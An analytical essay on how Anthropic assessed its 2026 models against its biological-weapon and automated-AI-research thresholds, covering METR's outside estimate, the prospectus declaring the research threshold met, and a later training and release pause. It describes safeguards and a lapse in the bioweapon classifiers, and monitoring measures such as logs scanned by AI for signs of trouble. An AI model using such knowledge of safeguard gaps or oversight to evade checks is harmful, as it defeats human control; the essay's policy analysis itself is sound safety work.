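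There is a good case for the new wording. "Significantly help" could describe almost any capable scientific assistant, because reading papers faster and making fewer mistakes helps a skilled team at every stage. A threshold that every strong model crosses can't separate dangerous models from merely useful ones. The new text names the obstacle that Anthropic thinks stops such teams, so it fits the view that thresholds track severity.

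The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic raised the amount of help a model must give to meet the threshold between its February and August Risk Reports. In February, its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, which it judged could not yet give well-resourced actors any uplift with novel weapons. By August, it had three much stronger models, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several releases' worth of progress. It is much harder to say that a model of that strength gives a skilled team no significant help.

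Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. He also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading lab will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he thinks the lab will act as though it had crossed.

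The lower severity bar is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't just trying to keep its models below the threshold, since counting smaller disasters wouldn't help it do that. The evidence is weak, though, because a model that can't replace the specialist stays below the threshold even with the lower severity bar. Anthropic could settle most of the argument by assessing the Mythos models under both wordings and publishing both results.

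### Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and introduced protective measures for both. It therefore added safeguards against novel weapons, the risk CB-2 covers, before finding that any model had reached that threshold. In February, its only measure against such weapons had been to keep monitoring what its models could do.

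Anthropic took similar precautions with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but at that time it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. It took precautions with Mythos 5 even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed it.

Finding that the model had reached CB-2 would have changed little. Anthropic had already started on the wider ASL-3 protections it plans for CB-2. Beyond those, it plans to identify the most worrying routes to the kind of weapon CB-2 covers and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. The stricter safeguards are only recommendations for the industry. Because so little depends on the result, Anthropic has less reason to skew it, but outsiders also learn less about its safeguards from a finding that a model is below CB-2.

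Companies need to know whether their safeguards work, and the August report disclosed a failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. According to Webull, Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but accepted that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. It also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low" to "low". No capability test could have revealed the fault, because the model's abilities were the same with the filters on or off.

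An outside review of the evidence on the next model, Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach CB-2. But it found that the decision relied heavily on a few people's judgement. Experts who had worked with the model found that it lacked strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

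Three experts is a small number, even if each is very good. If each had a 30% chance of overlooking a real danger and their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook it about 3% of the time. People with similar training tend to have similar blind spots, so the true figure would be higher, but three opinions are too few to estimate how much higher.

The review also questioned one of the automated tests, a computer-based design task. Anthropic let the model use about $50 of computation, while the human participants had two to three hours each. The review estimated that, at specialist wages, the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can use more computation, so a low score may partly reflect the budget. Anthropic had apparently not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May. It had also not asked any outside group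 for an early assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had done so for some other dangers.

These are fair criticisms, but the reliance on experts counts against the view that labs only test what is easy. Judging whether a model could stand in for a leading specialist requires people who know what such specialists do, and their time is scarce and expensive. Anthropic gave their judgments more weight than the automated scores. However, nobody else can rerun the test, and the review expressed doubt that this much checking would be enough for more powerful models. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

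OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes new exploratory tests in biology. Adding tests is the other obvious response when models score near the maximum on older ones. But until someone works out which score on the new tests would matter in the real world, OpenAI is relying on judgement, much as Anthropic is.

### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields, and the company assesses AI research first, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". But the threshold Anthropic wrote for this field has been hard to measure, and it can be met in two ways.

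The first is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic considers this met if it sees or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

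Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and improve their algorithms so that the same power achieves three times as much. Together these make a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which makes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

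The requirement is stricter than the word "double" suggests. If computing power still only triples during the year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. A company could also reach 81 by buying far more computing power, but then the threshold would not apply, because automation would not have caused the doubling. Making every researcher twice as productive is not enough either, because doubling effort does not necessarily double progress.

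An 81-fold gain in a year is still well short of the most acute danger described in the August report, which, according to Mowshowitz, is a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. In the same example, that is between three and ten normal years of progress in one. Anthropic treats the doubling as a possible early warning of such a gain, not as proof that it has begun. In this case, the company seems to have started from a severe outcome and set a warning threshold below it.

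Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, when it wrote that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed a case in which research gets harder and progress would fall to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools double it back to the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than speed up.

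That makes sense if the danger is a runaway process. It also makes the threshold somewhat easier to measure, since Anthropic now compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it has observed, which is much less open to argument, as well as with the rate it would expect without AI. But AI could be doing most of a lab's research without the threshold being reached, and people might understand less and less of how their own models were made. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds with lighter requirements.

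### After the task tests saturated

In February, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research, but its existing tests were saturating and it already hoped to find new ways to assess this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence in the February report. But METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, and that this could add to the danger. It asked for staff surveys with more people and finer-grained answers, and for leading indicators, signs that appear before the results do.

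By August the best task-based tests had saturated, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" with noticeably less conviction. The report included a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model scoring about 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2.

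CoBench is a much closer match to the threshold than a standard coding benchmark, because its problems come from the jobs in question. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so the scores understate the share of all past problems that these models can handle. CoBench also covers only part of a researcher's work, diagnosing problems that someone has already noticed. Choosing what to work on may be harder, and a test made of solved problems can't measure it.

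Two measures also gave different pictures of how far Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5. On CoBench, Model 2 scored more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's result to the 85% mark. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of ordinary progress. He suspects that the index score is too low, because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and may not have tried to give it a broad range of skills. If so, a general index could miss the kind of model that matters most to this threshold.

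Because tests of single models no longer settled the question, much depended on the second route, the overall pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

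METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

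Calling 1.97 "less than 2" is not dishonest, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3 and not known how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. The measurement was too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything, and the useful information is that Anthropic could not tell which side of the threshold it was on.

### An outside estimate

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. For its main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's index scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

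The last column of the table converts each estimate into a yearly gain, using the policy's example of a normal year as a ninefold increase. The conversion is rough because index points and the policy's "effective scaleup" are different units.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
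| METR's main measurement | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65-fold (27 to 470) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| The same, using all developers' models | 1.4 | 22-fold |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The threshold is near the middle of this range, so reasonable people could use the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it, and reading the index more carefully would not have settled the matter. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

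The policy's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared both with the past and with what Anthropic might have achieved today without AI. The actual pace is 1.9 times the past one, which is close to the threshold. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If it is right, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and the actual pace would be only about 1.6 times that, some way below the threshold.

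Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), highlights another of METR's findings, that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding is relevant to the policy's last condition, which requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

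Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. The reason has some merit, because faster research everywhere is the danger the threshold describes. But the redactions mean the public has to rely on whichever evaluator the company lets in, more so for this threshold than for the biological ones.

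### Met on expectation

Anthropic announced in an unusual place, its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. The company filed the prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and described the threshold there as a risk for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
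|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

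In the second amendment, Anthropic said it had based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later.

The system card and the filing can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The system card is about one model, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its researchers. METR (2026), an outside evaluation, supported this. It tested an early version in September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to automate AI research fully. The filing is about the pace of the whole company, which can't be measured by evaluating a single model.

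Anthropic's policy lets it act on what it expects because, as it wrote in the filing, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score shows how good the research was some months ago. In the policy's example figures, a normal month brings a 1.2-fold gain and a month at double pace brings a 1.44-fold gain, a difference that errors in a benchmark index can easily hide. After a year the gains would be 9-fold and 81-fold, but a warning at that point would be very late.

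Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold met is probably the clearest case in these policies of a company giving a danger more weight than its own measurements. No test result required the decision, and the evidence in its latest system card suggested the threshold had not been met. A company that relied only on measurements would have waited a few more months for data.

The circumstances weaken the point somewhat. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to err on the side of disclosure, which it does not have when writing a system card. METR had also published its estimate five days earlier. A forecast is also harder for outsiders to examine than a trend, and Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the things METR could not share. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind,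 how much acceleration it expected or when.

It's also unclear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The policy lists measures for this threshold, including ambitious security research, systematic tests of how Anthropic's models behave, and logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. Writing about the August report, Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to completing these measures and that they would not be enough anyway. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

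Some of the firmer rules, including the one that can require an outside review of a Risk Report, apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined in the policy as one that crosses this threshold. But in November Anthropic declared that its rate of progress had met the threshold and that its newest released model had not. Under a literal reading of the policy, the company could meet the threshold without having any model that does. Anthropic might well commission the review anyway, since METR has already done something similar, but the policy seems to have been written without this case in mind.

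### The pause announced on November 30

Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of the next model's main training from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Separately, it paused the general release of new advanced models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm.

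These decisions seem to have rested on judgement rather than a threshold. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the training delay did not follow from a specific incident or security concern, but was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, gives a similar reason for the release pause, that safety and security should keep up with the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing down at what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but rejects a general halt to AI development.

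Anthropic's policy allows this but doesn't require it. The company promises to delay development in certain situations, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. The situation in that example hardly applied, because OpenAI was close behind or slightly ahead, depending on the benchmark.

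The AI research threshold may still have influenced the decision. Anthropic had declared it met only 20 days before, and two of the measures slow the process that the threshold describes: waiting before using a new model to help build the next one, and training the next model later. A six-week delay is more than a token gesture, because at double the old pace it gives up about as much progress as three months used to bring.

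The release pause fits the threshold less well, because the threshold is mainly about what models do inside the company, and a lab that stops releasing models can still use them for research. In the summer, Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally and had no plans to sell it. Holding models back from the public does more to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no threshold.

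The pause was a bigger commercial sacrifice for Anthropic than its decisions of 2025. Adding classifiers to Claude Opus 4 took some extra computing power, while stopping general releases gives competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic paused less than two weeks after it became answerable to public shareholders. This is good evidence that the company will make a real sacrifice even when no test result requires it. But Anthropic can also end the pause on its own judgement, and outsiders have no published score or capability they could use to check whether it had resumed too early.

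Amodei proposes a law rather than leaving this to companies' discretion. It would include "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve as well. Somebody would have to write those thresholds precisely enough for a regulator to enforce, which could be difficult. Anthropic knows its own research better than any regulator could, and it still reworded its threshold for AI research twice between February and July.
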